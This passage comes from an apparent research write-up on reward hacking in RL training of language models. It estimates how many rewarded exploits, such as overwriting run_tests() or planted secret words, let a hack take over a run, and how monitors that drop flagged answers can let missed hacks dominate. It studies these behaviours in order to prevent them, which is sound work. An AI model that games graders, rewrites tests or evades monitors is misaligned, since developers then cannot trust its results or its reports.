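| Empty answers, two patterns planted | 256 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3–1.8% | 40–60 | 170–200 |
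| Overwriting `run_tests()` | 256 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.09% | 80–100 | 18–23 |
| "Copper" | 128 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.31% | 45 | 18 |
| "Ocean" | 128 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.47% | 44 | 26 |
| "Midnight" | 128 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.56% | 18 | 36 |
| "Forgotten" | 128 | 10⁻⁴ | 7.81% | 11 | 110 |

(The words come from Prime Intellect's story experiment. The three teams defined a takeover differently, and the mathematics runs had the lowest bar, a rise of five percentage points.)

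The model that overwrote `run_tests()` learned the trick from more than 20 examples. If its hacking rate grew smoothly from 0.09% to 30% over 90 steps, it would have produced about 1,200 hacks. But a developer can measure only the starting rate beforehand, and on that basis this exploit needed about a tenth as much as the empty answers did.

A simple calculation shows why the number depends on the training settings. Suppose an exploit has its own adjustable weight, a small probability p, and an average advantage A over the policy's other answers. With a learning rate of η, each step raises its log-probability by about

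η · A · p

so the exploit speeds up as it spreads, and takes over after roughly 1 / (ηAp) steps. With N rollouts per step, the expected number of exploits at the starting rate is then

N · p · 1 / (ηAp) = N / (ηA)

The starting rate cancels out. A higher learning rate or a larger advantage lowers the number, but a larger batch raises it because each exploit is averaged with more answers.

*Steering RL Training* reports such a failure in a run where the researchers dropped every answer that a monitor flagged as a hack. When the monitor began to flag more than half of the answers, the batch shrank, the few hacks it missed had more influence on training, and hacking soon became dominant.

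Prime Intellect's words fit the calculation less well. It predicts the same number for every word, but the observed number rose from 18 for "copper" to 110 for "forgotten". Rare words took off sooner than expected. The calculation leaves out the parameters that different answers share and the way common optimizers rescale each update, so a prediction for a larger run could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

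### A run of 100 million rollouts

A run can grow by taking more steps or by using more rollouts per step, and the two have different effects. The table assumes a fixed learning rate and a starting point of 300 rewarded exploits with 256 rollouts per step.

| Run | Rollouts per step | Steps | Rewarded exploits needed | Lowest starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics experiment | 256 | 300 | 300 | 0.4% |
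| 100 million rollouts, same batch size | 256 | 390,625 | 300 | 0.0003% |
| 100 million rollouts, larger batches | 25,600 | 3,906 | 30,000 | 0.03% |

A run 1,300 times larger could therefore learn exploits 1,300 times rarer, or only 13 times rarer. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which would put the result between these two figures. If 20 rewarded exploits are enough, rather than 300, every rate in the last column falls by a factor of 15.

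Some of the null results might have been different in a larger run. Lyu and colleagues' original policy produced empty answers 0.011% of the time. Even if the judge accepted all of them, it would take about 2.8 million rollouts, 36 times as many as in their run, to get 300 rewarded empty answers. In a run of 100 million rollouts, each of EleutherAI's 26 loopholes would be available in about 3.8 million, so a starting exploit rate of 0.008% on those problems would be enough to produce 300 rewarded exploits.

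A rare exploit may disappear from the policy before it has been rewarded often enough, and these figures don't account for that. Lyu and colleagues found that planted strings became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them. An exploit that turns up once in a thousand steps isn't rewarded between appearances, while the model keeps changing for other reasons.

Large runs also make exploits harder to spot in advance. If a pattern is missing from 4,000 sampled answers, its rate is probably below 0.075%, but a long run might find an exploit with a rate of only 0.0003%, which is 250 times lower. A developer would have to sample about a million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing such an exploit at least once. That would take a lot of compute, but Deng and colleagues sampled about that many before training, with 1,024 answers to each of their 992 problems.

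### What else changes with scale

A model that has read more about test frameworks, benchmarks and earlier reward hacks during pretraining probably tries more exploits from the start. In the calculation above, raising the starting rate a hundredfold has the same effect as training for a hundred times as many steps.

Larger models don't always learn an exploit sooner. Prime Intellect trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to use the word "silver" under three different prompts, and the larger model was slower with each. With no extra instruction, the word became dominant at step 64 in the smaller model and step 66 in the larger one. With a prompt that forbade writing about metals, it became dominant sooner in both models, at steps 41 and 53, perhaps because mentioning metals made the models more likely to write about them. With a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for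 any scoring pattern, it became dominant at step 51 in the smaller model but still hadn't by step 100 in the larger one.

A larger run covers more kinds of task, so each narrow loophole works on a smaller share of them. But it favours habits that earn reward on many tasks, such as looking for the grader. Exploits can also spread from one task to another. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank coding problems by how much rewarding a hack on one would encourage hacks on the others. One answer to the top-ranked problem returned fixed results for three inputs and 0 for everything else, a trick that is easy to copy. A developer could remove or repair highly ranked problems before training.

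**Better graders and monitoring.** Exposure is the amount of training multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts exploits, so a developer can offset a thousandfold increase in training by making the grader accept exploits a thousand times less often. Repairing a known loophole is more effective because it reduces the acceptance rate for that loophole to zero. But Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove bad environments.

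A stricter grader can encourage exploits if it makes honest work harder. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which should have ruled out the secret word, "silver". The model used "silver" more readily, because it could no longer improve much on the stated requirements and the secret word was the only way left to gain reward.

Monitors have a similar weakness on hard problems. In the `run_tests()` experiment, a hack that escaped the monitor earned 3.5 points and one that was caught earned 0.5. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average is

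0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Once the model solves about 35% of its problems, honest attempts earn more than hacking, averaging about 1.25 even after false alarms. But hacking still earns more on problems the model can't solve, where a wrong answer earns only 0.5, and one run with such a monitor ended with a high rate of hacking. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would lower the hack's average reward to −0.1, but would also punish honest answers more severely whenever the monitor wrongly flagged them.

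### Exploits that stay out of reach

More training helps surprisingly little with long exploits that pay nothing until they are complete. Suppose an exploit has n steps and the policy takes each one with probability q, given the steps before it. The whole sequence then has a probability of qⁿ. If a run of R rollouts needs 300 successes, the longest exploit it can learn has

n = ln(300 / R) / ln(q)

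steps, rounded down.

| Chance of taking each step | Longest exploit with 76,800 rollouts | Longest exploit with 100 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 steps | 5 steps |
| 50% | 8 steps | 18 steps |
| 90% | 52 steps | 120 steps |

Making the run 1,300 times larger roughly doubles the length of the exploits it can reach. Raising the chance of each step from 10% to 90% multiplies that length by more than 20. Run-time search raises that chance, so an agent can reach a forty-step exploit that is far out of reach for an evolved program, even if the agent's training run is no larger.

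The limit then depends mostly on what the agent can find out. If the verifier's forty-character string is random and stored where the agent can't read it, the agent can only guess. Even with 100 million rollouts, its chance of ever guessing the string would be about one in 10⁶³.
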